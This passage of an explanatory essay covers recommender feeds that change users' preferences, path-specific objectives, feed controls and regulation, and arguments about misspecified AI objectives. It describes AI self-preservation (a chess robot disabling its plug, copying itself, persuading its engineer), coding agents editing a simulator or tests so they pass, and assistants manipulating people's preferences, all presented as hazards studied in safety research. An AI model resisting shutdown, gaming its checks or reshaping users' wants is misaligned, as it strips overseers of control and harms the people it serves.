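Engineers can keep the proxy and instead remove the incentive to change people. The simplest way is to keep the system myopic, so that it gains nothing by showing the supermarket loaf video. But the company then also loses the harmless uses of foresight, such as starting a viewer on the first episode of a series she will love. The company can also restore the incentive without noticing, by keeping whichever version of its feed earns the most over several weeks.

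Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a system that can still plan any distance ahead but gets no credit for reward it gains through changes in the user. They call a user's preferences *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to write down which ones a system should promote and easy for a system to do harm by deliberately influencing them. They aim to spare designers from deciding what people should want.

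The method uses the causal influence diagrams described earlier, which Everitt, Ortega and colleagues had used in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019). For the video app, a small diagram would have two paths:

recommendation → her tastes → later clicks → reward

recommendation → series she has started → later clicks → reward

A *path-specific objective* counts the reward that arrives by the lower path and ignores the app's effect on the upper one. To score a recommendation, the app works out what would follow from it if the viewer's tastes were what they would have been after some default recommendation. It also has to exclude any indirect effect on her tastes, such as that of a series that gradually changes what she likes.

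In the bread example, the loaf video raised the viewer's chance of clicking on later baking videos from 40% to 70%. The path-specific objective scores those later videos as if the chance were still 40%. Over ten recommendations, the totals are:

| | Actual expected clicks | Clicks that earn credit |
|---|---|---|
| Baking videos only | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Loaf video first | 6.4 | 3.7 |

The app now shows her baking videos from the start, because showing the loaf video loses 0.3 clicks and gains nothing that the objective counts. It would still recommend the first episode of the baking series if she clicks on the later episodes because she has started the series, and not because her tastes have changed. In practice, someone has to distinguish between these two reasons for clicking, and Ozzie Gooen's doubts about separating preferences from information apply here too.

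Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a machine that is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point, because most of the ice cream has melted by then. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the machine can barge them into the river. An ordinary reward-maximising machine barges them. A machine with the path-specific objective scores every plan as if the person were still on the path, so barging doesn't raise a plan's score, and the machine goes the long way.

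If the person is already in the river for some other reason, the machine takes the short path. If our viewer's sister gets her into baking, the app can start showing her baking videos. Farquhar and colleagues think designers often want this flexibility. But an app that changed someone by accident could also benefit from the change. In one version of the experiment, the machine made a random move a tenth of the time, so it occasionally knocked the person into the river by accident and then took the short path.

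Designers also have to choose the default. They could hold the viewer's tastes where they are now, apply a rule for how tastes usually drift, or simulate how hers would develop under a different recommender that they trust. Farquhar and colleagues consider the simulation the most principled choice, but it requires a good model of how people change. No experiment can measure the necessary quantity directly over more than one step, because that would require a viewer who had experienced all the other effects of the loaf video but whose tastes had developed as if she had never seen it. The company must therefore rely on assumptions, and with a bad model it could credit the recommender for the wrong clicks.

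### Why people change anyway

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. They treated readers' interests as delicate but allowed the recommender to influence readers' loyalty to the site, because a site may earn loyalty by giving good service. With the path-specific objective, readers' interests drifted less than under the usual training. The recommenders were about as accurate, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping slowed the drift only at first.

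The researchers used the path-specific objective to decide which recommenders to copy. A company would have to use a similar objective to choose between versions of its feed. If it trained each version with a path-specific objective but then kept the one with the highest total engagement, it would again be rewarding feeds for changing their users.

Readers' interests on the simulated site still changed, even when the recommender chose articles at random, because the simulation made people more interested in whatever they saw. An accurate recommender shows each reader the same subject more often, so it changes her interests faster even if it gains nothing by doing so. The main weakness of removing the incentive is that a system can still change people as a side effect of showing them what they want now.

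Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if what it protects is *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which comes apart if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically when others try to influence them in different directions. But they add that this could fail if the content that most interests someone now would also radicalise them.

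The experiment on X gives some reason to doubt that political opinions are stable in this sense. Turning on X's algorithm shifted opinions within seven weeks, and nobody has shown that the algorithm had learned to shift them. If the shift was a side effect of showing people popular posts, a path-specific objective would not have prevented it.

The method also protects only what designers think to list. Facebook's notification system could have a path-specific objective that covered political views and still learn to get people into the habit of checking their phones, if the company classed that habit as loyalty.

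### Telling the feed what to show

Users who dislike what a feed has inferred about them could correct it directly. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has acknowledged that it became harder for people to control their feeds as recommendations took over. They used to do so by choosing whom to follow, but Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* quotes him as saying that this tool "quietly stopped working". Instagram now gives people a list of topics based on their activity, which they can edit.

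In October 2026, Meta went further and began letting Facebook users describe what they want in their own words. According to Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026), a language model interprets the request, and recommendations change within the same session. Users can also explain *why* they disliked a post, which a click can't convey. These controls let people express wishes about their own wants, which viewing times don't record. With such controls, our viewer could have asked for fewer political videos in August, when she was watching them every night and wishing she could stop.

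A problem arises if she watches a political video the following evening anyway. Meta combines written requests with what it infers from behaviour, and Kumari (2026) points out in *Tired of AI slop?* that its ranking systems still decide what people see. Suppose political videos score 0.6 for our viewer and baking videos 0.4, and her request takes 0.3 off the political ones. Baking now leads by 0.4 to 0.3. During an election, she watches several political videos that friends send her, and the app raises its prediction for such videos from 0.6 to 0.8. Even after the deduction they score 0.5, so they return to the top of her feed, although she never withdrew the request. Meta hasn't published a formula like this, but any system that weighs a request against behaviour can override the request in the same way.

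In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026), who studies news recommenders, argues that a feed should follow some requests regardless of the reader's behaviour. Trattner imagines someone who spends two weeks reading about an illness because a friend may have it. The friend turns out to be fine, but the feed keeps bringing up the illness. Resetting the whole feed doesn't solve this, because the reader loses the preferences she wanted to keep and the system starts learning from her behaviour again. Trattner proposes that if she pauses a subject for a month, it should stay paused unless she changes her mind, even if she reads a related article. A softer request to "show less" could still adapt to her behaviour, as long as the platform explained the difference.

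Trattner's rule would give August's wish priority over August's clicks. It also avoids the charge of paternalism, because the viewer sets the restriction herself and can lift it. Platforms could test the rule by checking whether an excluded subject reappears early and whether "show less" makes a subject appear less often.

Interviewing people about what they want from a feed may work better than giving them manual settings. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of people who were interviewed preferred the resulting feed to a baseline feed, though 29% still preferred the baseline. Among people who used structured manual settings instead, 33% preferred the resulting feed and 28% preferred the baseline, which is not a reliable difference.

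A chronological feed is a blunter form of control. In September 2026, YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reported that 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, however, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% algorithmic ones. People who enjoy algorithmic feeds may use social media more, or using it more may lead people to prefer such feeds. We can't tell which from a single survey. Either way, a company that measures success by total time spent will give the most weight to its heaviest users, who are more likely to prefer the algorithm.

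Perhaps few people act on what they tell pollsters. About three quarters of the participants in the experiment on X were on the algorithmic feed when it began, though switching takes only a moment. Social Media Today predicts, without giving figures, that people won't use Instagram's topic controls either. If that is right, Meta can offer the controls without losing much engagement. The controls would also do nothing for the people Trattner worries about, who never open the settings and depend on the defaults. Switching to a chronological feed wouldn't necessarily undo earlier changes either, since people who did so on X kept much the same opinions.

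### What the American trials changed

Thousands of Americans have sued social media companies for designing platforms that they say addicted them as children. In March 2026, in the first individual case to reach a verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. Duffy reports in *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* (2026) that the jurors decided the companies knew their design was dangerous and failed to warn of the risks. The damages came to $6 million, of which Meta was to pay 70%. In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies have appealed.

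The verdict has little bearing on whether a recommender changes what people want. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects companies from liability for what their users post, so the jurors had to ignore the content of the posts and videos the plaintiff had seen. Her lawyers concentrated on endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*. They had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, which Meta blamed on her troubled home life. Damages also don't require a company to change its ranking formula, although the prospect of many more awards might persuade it to.

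Companies have since settled many of the cases heading for trial. Jury selection for the next Los Angeles trial began in late October, but Meta, TikTok and YouTube had settled by the end of the month, and only Snap was still expected to face the jury, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). About 9,800 personal injury cases are pending, according to Bloomberg figures cited in Morris's *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*.

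Meta's settlement with 47 states in August 2026 will change its apps more than the verdict did. According to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026), the terms include a hard cap on children's daily use, enforced pauses, no push notifications during school hours, and limits on features such as "like" counts. *Social media giants face thousands of US lawsuits* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) puts the settlement's value at up to $18 billion over ten years.

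None of the terms Ortutay lists changes what the feed maximises. The cap weakens the incentive to change a child's tastes, because the system has fewer recommendations in which to benefit from the change. But in the bread example, the loaf video had made up for its initial loss by the third recommendation, and a child who reaches the cap one day will return the next.

### What European law asks of a recommender

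According to Trattner's summary of the European Union's Digital Services Act, Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering posts, users must be able to switch between them easily. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling the user. A platform can comply with both articles and still maximise engagement in the feed that most people see.

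The Act also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, and the Commission has used this duty to challenge the design of feeds. In February 2026, it preliminarily found TikTok's addictive design in breach. The changes it sought included screen breaks, the gradual removal of features such as infinite scroll, and "adapting its recommender system", according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*. TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In July, the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Instagram and Facebook. It was more specific about the objective this time, and wants Meta to make its recommender "less engagement-oriented", according to SCL's *European Commission finds Instagram and Facebook’s addictive design breaches DSA*.

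Meta can reply before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6% of Meta's worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs*. The demand might not survive a challenge. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls its legal basis contestable.

It is also unclear what would satisfy it. Meta could reduce the weight on comments or add survey answers to its formula, and either would make the feed somewhat less engagement-oriented. But a feed can depend less on engagement and have a stronger incentive to change people. A myopic system that maximises clicks gains nothing from changing what someone will want next month, even though it is entirely engagement-oriented. A system that maximises her reported satisfaction over a year is much less engagement-oriented,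 and it could gain a great deal from changing what she wants. A regulator concerned about changes in preferences would have to ask what the system counts, how far ahead it counts its rewards, and how the company chooses between versions of the feed.

The Commission's most recent case concerns something closer to preference change. In November 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok had not done enough about "rabbit holes" in its "For You" feed. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* explains that the more someone interacts with a type of content, the more of it the algorithm recommends, which can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Dittmer (2026) says in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that the findings closely match Amnesty International's research on children who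 had watched videos about mental health, and calls for clear industry-wide rules.

The Commission's complaint applies even if TikTok's algorithm never learned to make anyone sad. If sad people tend to watch sad videos, a myopic system would produce the same loop, so removing the incentive to change users would not break it. TikTok could instead limit how many sad videos the feed shows one person in an evening. Engineers could add that limit without deciding what the feed should maximise, and outsiders could check it by opening test accounts and counting the videos.

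## Why does a wrong objective do more damage in a more capable machine?

At an MIT aerospace symposium in October 2014, an audience member asked Elon Musk whether he planned to go into artificial intelligence and whether it was anywhere near ready. Musk replied that it was probably our biggest existential threat, and that he was increasingly inclined to want national and perhaps international oversight. *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (Kedmey, 2014) quotes him as saying, "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon." He said the man in the stories who has a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, but that it "doesn't work out," according to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*.

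The remark expresses a fear of losing control but doesn't explain why we would. Musk had met people who had reasons for this fear. According to CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies risks to human survival, he had joined its advisory board some months earlier and had tweeted about *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. These people argue, roughly, that we can't write down everything we care about, and that a machine good at maximising an objective will sacrifice whatever we leave out. If the machine is capable enough, we may not be able to stop it in time.

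### Bottles, brooms and gold

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, set out much of this argument in a lecture in December 1959. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes programs that learned to play draughts from the record of earlier games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat the people who had programmed them. Wiener thought people could probably work out eventually how any machine reached its decisions, but might do so long after it mattered.

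Wiener gives the example of a bottle factory that a machine runs for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with an enormous stock of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could switch the factory off at any time during those months, but he doesn't know that he needs to. Wiener compares this to a nervous disorder in which a patient's muscles work but send him no signals about his position, so he can't stand up.

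Wiener's other examples have worse consequences. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he can't make it stop. Wiener also imagined a learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, so its programmers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even though the country was destroyed. Wiener concluded that if we can't interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

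Russell compares the designer of such a machine to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Midas got exactly what he asked for and starved, because his food turned to gold too. Anyone might make the mistake of naming one thing they want and forgetting the others. It killed Midas because the wish worked on everything he touched and he couldn't take it back. If he could have cancelled it at his first meal, the same mistake would have done little harm.

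### Wouldn't an intelligent machine know what we meant?

The psychologist Steven Pinker has objected that a machine clever enough to take over the world would surely understand what people meant by their instructions. On this view, Midas's wish was granted literally because the magic had no intelligence. A competent servant would have checked whether he wanted his food to turn to gold too.

The usual reply is that understanding what someone wants is different from acting on it. A con man may understand that a widow wants to keep her savings and still take them. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls the general point the *orthogonality thesis*: more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any *final goal*, a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A machine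 could have a great deal of this skill and use all of it to calculate the digits of pi.

Bostrom draws some support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. But Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if knowing what is good motivates some agents, a machine might have another goal that overrides that motive, or it might plan brilliantly but lack the ability to grasp moral facts.

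This reply shows that understanding isn't enough to make a machine safe, but it is weaker than it may look, because the thesis is only about which machines are possible, not which ones companies will build. Bostrom thought it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that cared only about the digits of pi than one that valued human welfare. That was a natural view in 2012, when people tended to imagine programmers writing a goal in code. Today's chatbots learn from an enormous amount of human writing and take requests in ordinary language. If Midas asked one to make everything he touched turn to gold, it would very likely warn him that this would include his food.

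Pinker is therefore right that literal-mindedness is a smaller danger than the fables suggest. The remaining danger is that training rewards something other than what people meant. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained could evidently give sound advice, because it did so for everyone except the users who rewarded indulgence. A better understanding of people would have made it more harmful, because it would have picked out the susceptible users more accurately.

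### Ten hours a week

A wrong objective can work well for a while and then do harm, even if nobody changes it. Suppose our viewer asks an AI assistant to plan her ten free hours each week. She values both baking, which gets *a* hours, and seeing friends, which gets *b* hours. The value of her week is

√a + √b, where a + b = 10

Because of the square roots, the first hour of either activity is worth more to her than the tenth. The assistant can measure only the time her oven is on, so its objective is to make *a* as large as possible. She starts with two hours of baking.

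| Hours of baking (what the assistant counts) | Hours with friends | Value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At first the assistant helps her, because she had been baking too little. Anyone who checked on her as she went from two hours to five would have concluded that baking time was an excellent objective. After that, each extra hour makes her week worse, and at eight hours it is no better than it was at two. The last hour makes it worse by 0.84, more than the previous four hours combined, so an assistant that is fairly good at raising its score does her little harm, while one that is perfect at it does a lot.

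*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. In their model, a person values several features of the world and would always like more of each. A machine's objective counts some of these features and omits at least one. Every feature uses some of a limited supply of resources. Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted feature will be at its lowest possible level, so in the example, time with friends falls to zero. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the machine could score higher by moving some of that feature's resources to one that counts, so it wouldn't have settled.

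Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this isn't necessarily bad. If our viewer hardly cared about her friends, ten hours of baking might be close to ideal. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which she is certain to end up arbitrarily badly off. First, for any level of value u, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least u to her must be bounded. Loosely, this means that if the machine pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than u, so no amount of baking could make up for an unlimited loss elsewhere. Second, some omitted feature must be able to fall far enough.

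Our viewer's week doesn't meet the last condition. She can't spend less than zero hours with her friends, so her total never drops below 3.16. If the assistant had left out her health instead, her total could have dropped much further.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also apply their model to a feed. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four quantities can't add up to more than 100. The best feed scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. If the objective counts only revenue and engagement quality, and none of the four can fall below zero, a perfect optimiser scores about 7.1 on each of those two and zero on the others, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, optimising the feed for any two of the four eventually left the designers worse off than at the start.

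The theorem's relevance to real systems depends on whether everything people value competes for the same resources, and often it doesn't. A farmer whose only objective is to sell milk still feeds his cows, and a recommender that drove its users to despair might lose them. NeurIPS accepted the paper, but its *Consequences of Misaligned AI Meta Review* (2020) lists the theorem's relevance to current real-world settings among the reviewers' concerns.

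Protection that depends on usefulness ends when the usefulness does. A farmer, for example, may well send a cow to slaughter when she stops giving milk. Bostrom similarly warns that a machine that served people only because doing so furthered its goal could turn on them as soon as it found a better way to achieve that goal. A more capable machine would have more such alternatives.

### Speed, scale and noticing in time

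Our viewer could avoid most of the harm by checking her timetable early enough. Suppose that each day the assistant moves one hour of her weekly schedule from friends to baking. If she checks after three days, she finds five hours of each and can stop it there, with a week worth 4.47. If she waits seven days, she is baking for nine hours and her week is worth 4.00. If her values and the assistant's objective were the same but the assistant was faster, it could move all eight hours on the first night, and her week would be worth 3.16 before either check.

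Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular checks can make a person better off, as well as limit the damage. They define the *sensitivity* of a feature as the value a person gets from a little more of it, divided by the resources used to provide it. At the start, another hour of baking is worth about 0.35 to our viewer and another hour with friends about 0.18, so an assistant that counts only baking initially makes her better off. At eight hours of baking, the two figures have swapped, and the assistant should count time with friends instead. If the person keeps replacing the objective with one that counts whichever feature is most sensitive at the time, and the machine doesn't waste resources, each small step makes her better off until the sensitivities are equal.

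This guarantee holds only under three conditions. First, the machine must change the world slowly compared with the time between checks. Second, people must know the state of the things they care about. If an assistant sent our viewer a weekly report of her baking hours, she would see only good news, much as the factory owner could watch his output of bottles rise. Third, the machine must not interfere with people's attempts to change its objective.

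The damage also grows with the number of people a system affects. If an assistant mismanages one woman's week, she loses a few evenings, and her friends will probably ask where she has been. If it plans the weeks of a hundred million people, it repeats the error for all of them, and it may be hard to find anyone with an ordinary social life for comparison. Some losses also remain after the objective is corrected. Our viewer can free her evenings by editing the timetable, but a friend she has ignored for a year may not come back.

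The argument so far also applies to machines that don't resist correction. A fast system with an incomplete objective and many users can do a lot of harm even if anyone at the company could turn it off.

### The chess robot and the plug

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently capable machine would resist correction even if nobody designed it to. His example, from a 2008 talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess once someone turns it off, so any plan in which people can turn it off scores worse than an otherwise identical plan in which they can't.

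Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, argues that a chess-playing robot would have a reason to break into computers and rob banks, because more computing power would improve its play and money would buy chess books and tutors. It would also resist an engineer who tried to make it play draughts as well, because it would then play less chess. The robot needs no malice to do any of this. Killing the engineer would be an option because the robot's objective doesn't count his death as a loss.

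Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives". Researchers now more often call them instrumental goals, since they are means to other ends. Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some of them would be useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. The five he lists are staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, getting better technology and acquiring resources. A modest goal doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. A machine told to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use any amount of further resources to check the count, if checking had no downside for it.

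Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has objected that the urge to dominate is a product of human evolution, and that machines won't have it unless someone builds it in. Omohundro's audiences also seem to have found his idea hard to accept. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, he recalls people standing up red in the face to argue, though he says his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with it (Omohundro, 2016).

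LeCun is probably right about urges, but the argument doesn't depend on them. Bostrom, who dislikes the word "drive", observes that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return. People do it because not doing it would interfere with nearly everything else they want. A machine could avoid being switched off for a similar reason, without fear or a desire for power.

The harder question is when resisting would pay. Suppose the chess robot will win 100 more games if it keeps running, but there is a 10% chance that the engineer will unplug it before it wins any. On average it will win 90. It could instead try to disable the plug, which takes up time worth two wins and works with probability q. Its expected number of wins is then

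88 + 10q

This is more than 90 only if q is above 0.2. Trying to disable the plug is therefore a mistake for a clumsy robot, especially if a failed attempt would bring the engineer, but a robot that would almost certainly succeed gains about eight games by trying. Greater capability can thus create an incentive to resist even when the objective stays the same.

The robot also needs to be able to act away from the chessboard. An ordinary chess program can only choose chess moves, and no sequence of them will disable a plug. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) scorns the leap from programs like this to machines that threaten whatever stands in their way. That criticism is fair against anyone who thinks today's chess programs are dangerous, but it has less force against a system that can write code, send emails and spend money.

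Bostrom's argument for self-preservation also assumes a goal that extends some way into the future, so a system with ten minutes of work gains little from still running tomorrow. He accepts that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to use them easily or faces rivals of similar power.

Finally, designers can penalise resistance, since Omohundro defines his drives as tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly counteracts them. If the engineer subtracts 50 points for disabling the plug, the robot should leave it alone. But the robot might still copy itself to another computer, or persuade the engineer that everything is fine. The engineer would have to anticipate and penalise each of these routes, which puts him back in the position of Midas, trying to list everything he didn't want turned to gold.

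### Harmless when weak, useful in between

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) tries to describe mathematically how the danger depends on capability. It studies *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes and ignore how the machine brings them about. An untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies on the floor, so it does no harm even with a terrible objective of this kind, but a superintelligent robot with the same objective might rearrange the world to achieve it.

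Marklund and colleagues' more practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective is based on the number of power cuts and whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most power cuts happen because protective equipment shuts down part of the grid when a reading looks dangerous. A capable agent could reduce power cuts by raising the level at which the equipment reacts, and keep passing the tests by editing the simulator. An agent that could barely write working code could do neither. The researchers compare editing the simulator to recent reports of coding agents changing tests to pass them.

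Once engineers have noticed a trick like this, they can usually change the objective to rule it out. Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to rule out in advance. Their main theorem puts a lower limit on how much information about people's values an objective must contain if a machine that maximises it perfectly is to be safe. The minimum, in bits, is

D / p

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over the situations the machine might face, that it could bring about any one outcome. D measures the gap between the performance people need and what they would get from a machine that maximised an arbitrary objective. Because p is usually tiny, a list of a few good outcomes isn't much use. The machine probably can't reach any of them, and it needs information about which other outcomes are acceptable.

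The size of this limit depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose the required performance is 0.5 and an arbitrary objective would give about 0.001, so that D is roughly 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is less than most photographs on a phone. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the machine might need millions or billions of outcomes. Nobody knows which figures are closer to the truth.

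The theorem also assumes that a machine can't infer anything about one outcome from learning whether another is good. Real values aren't like this, since a machine that learns that people hate one blackout has learned a lot about how they would feel about the next. Marklund and colleagues also consider a machine that generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between them, and argue that it would still need a prohibitive amount of information. This is still a pessimistic assumption about how systems learn what people want.

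A second, more encouraging result is that, under a mild condition, there is always some objective and some limit on how hard the machine optimises it that together leave people better off than they were without the machine, however little information they can supply. Our viewer's assistant would make the viewer better off if it stopped at five hours. Companies already apply such limits, for instance by keeping a chatbot close to the language model it started as, or by ending training early. But the limits also restrict what a system can achieve, so a company that wants a more capable product has a reason to loosen them.

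### Do present systems pursue one fixed goal?

All these arguments are about a machine that maximises a fixed objective, and probably no large AI system does exactly that. X's formula and ChatGPT's training both combine several signals, and a company can change the mix or withdraw a version that goes wrong, as OpenAI did when an update made ChatGPT too flattering.

Having many terms in the objective isn't much of a defence. If our viewer's assistant counted baking, exercise and piano practice, it would still cut her time with friends to nothing. Being able to change the objective is a much better defence, and it is the remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend. A bad feed is less frightening than Midas's wish because the company can usually change it the same day. The main obstacle is that the company may not want to.

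A deeper form of the objection is that training a system on an objective doesn't make it *pursue* that objective. Training changes a model's behaviour so that it scores better on the examples it meets. The result may be a collection of habits that work well in those situations, with nothing inside the system that corresponds to a goal. Such a system might do badly in a new situation, but it wouldn't scheme to avoid being switched off. Marklund and colleagues say their results cover any objective that today's methods produce, but they still assume a machine that finds the best possible policy for that objective. Bostrom's argument has a similar gap. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) notes that he supposes only that a superintelligent machine *could* have stable and overwhelming final goals.

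Omohundro argues that capable systems would turn themselves into maximisers. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, wasting petrol without ending up anywhere better. A system that could examine and rewrite itself would have a reason to remove such inconsistencies, and according to a well-known theorem in economics, an agent without them behaves as if it were maximising something. But the harm an inconsistency does depends on how often it comes up. Bostrom says this about inconsistent *beliefs*, which need not do an agent much harm if nobody can exploit them, and it seems just as true of preferences. A system that never has to choose between Memphis and Chicago has little to gain from making its preferences about them consistent.

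Commercial pressure seems a more likely route. Companies can train a system to imitate people, and the objective then scores the system's actions and gives it little reason to find strange new ones. But a system that only imitates people won't discover a cure that no person has thought of. To get one, as Marklund and colleagues point out, a company would have to reward the result without knowing how the system should reach it. The more often companies train systems this way, on longer tasks and with less supervision, the more the systems may resemble the machines in these arguments. Theory gives the least support to the next step, that the systems would keep a goal outside the tasks they trained on and act to protect it, and a proof about perfect maximisers can't settle whether they would.

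## Would a machine that is uncertain about its objective be safer?

To address the problem of fixed objectives, Russell proposes building machines that don't know exactly what their objective is. His three principles for developers are that the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, that it starts out unsure what those preferences are, and that it ultimately learns about them from what people do. The assistant that counted only our viewer's baking hours cut her time with friends to nothing. An assistant built on Russell's principles would allow for the possibility that it had missed something. The eight hours a week she already spent with friends would suggest that she valued that time, so the assistant would have a reason to ask before cutting it.

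Uncertainty about its objective does not by itself change how a machine should behave. If a machine thinks an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −20, and it can never find out which, it should act as if the action were worth the average, −5. Russell points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that this no longer holds when more evidence can arrive, because the machine may do better by waiting for it. His proposal therefore depends on people continuing to give the machine information while it works.

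### Assistance games

An *assistance game* is a mathematical version of the proposal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game between a person and a robot who receive the same reward. The reward depends on θ, which here describes what the person wants. She knows θ, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value, and it revises these probabilities as it watches her. Because they share a reward, both gain when she teaches the robot and it learns what she wants.

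An older method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, infers a person's goals by assuming that she pursues them efficiently. A robot that adopted those goals after watching her make coffee would try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot's objective is for her to have coffee. She can also do things that are inefficient but informative, such as showing the robot where she keeps the spare coffee.

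In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items of office supplies, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to her and a paperclip 0.49. If she were working alone, she would make two staples. But from this the robot would learn only that she prefers staples, not by how much, and it would probably make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 but shows that she hardly minds which she gets. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

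### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to a robot that could stop people from turning it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Acting at once includes any way of bypassing the person, such as disabling the switch.

Suppose our viewer's assistant could sign a lease on a bakery for her. It thinks there is a 60% chance that she really wants to run one, which would make the lease worth +10 to her, and a 40% chance that the bakery is only a daydream, which would make it worth −20. She knows which is true. The assistant's options are worth, on average:

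sign at once: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × −20) = −2

switch off: 0

ask and wait: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6

Asking is best because she will stop the assistant whenever signing would be a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, asking is never worse than the other two options, and is better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

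An assistant that was *certain* she wanted the bakery would expect 10 whether it signed at once or asked first, so it would gain nothing by deferring to her. If it thought there was even a 1% chance that she would say no by mistake, it would expect only 9.9 from asking and would do better to sign at once.

Engineers who penalise a machine for resisting have to anticipate every way it could resist. An assistant that is uncertain about its objective has no reason to resist in any of these ways, because by resisting it would lose the information it needs from the person it helps.

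### Changing the person instead of asking her

In these games θ never changes. The assistant can learn what the bakery is worth to her, but it can't change that value. Real preferences do change, and Russell's first principle doesn't specify which ones count when they do.

Suppose the designers score the result by what she wants afterwards. For a cost of 1, the assistant can spend a few weeks encouraging her until she is certain to value the lease at +10. Changing her and then signing is worth

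10 − 1 = 9

which beats the 6 from asking. The off switch gives her no protection here. The assistant can leave it in working order, encourage her for a few weeks and then ask, and she will say yes.

A feed could be uncertain about its users' tastes, learn about them from clicks, and still gain by changing those tastes, as with the supermarket loaf video. Russell found this fault in feeds, and he lists as an open problem how to ensure that machines have no incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues prove that, under fairly broad conditions, a system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to change a person whenever a permanent change would let her give higher average ratings.

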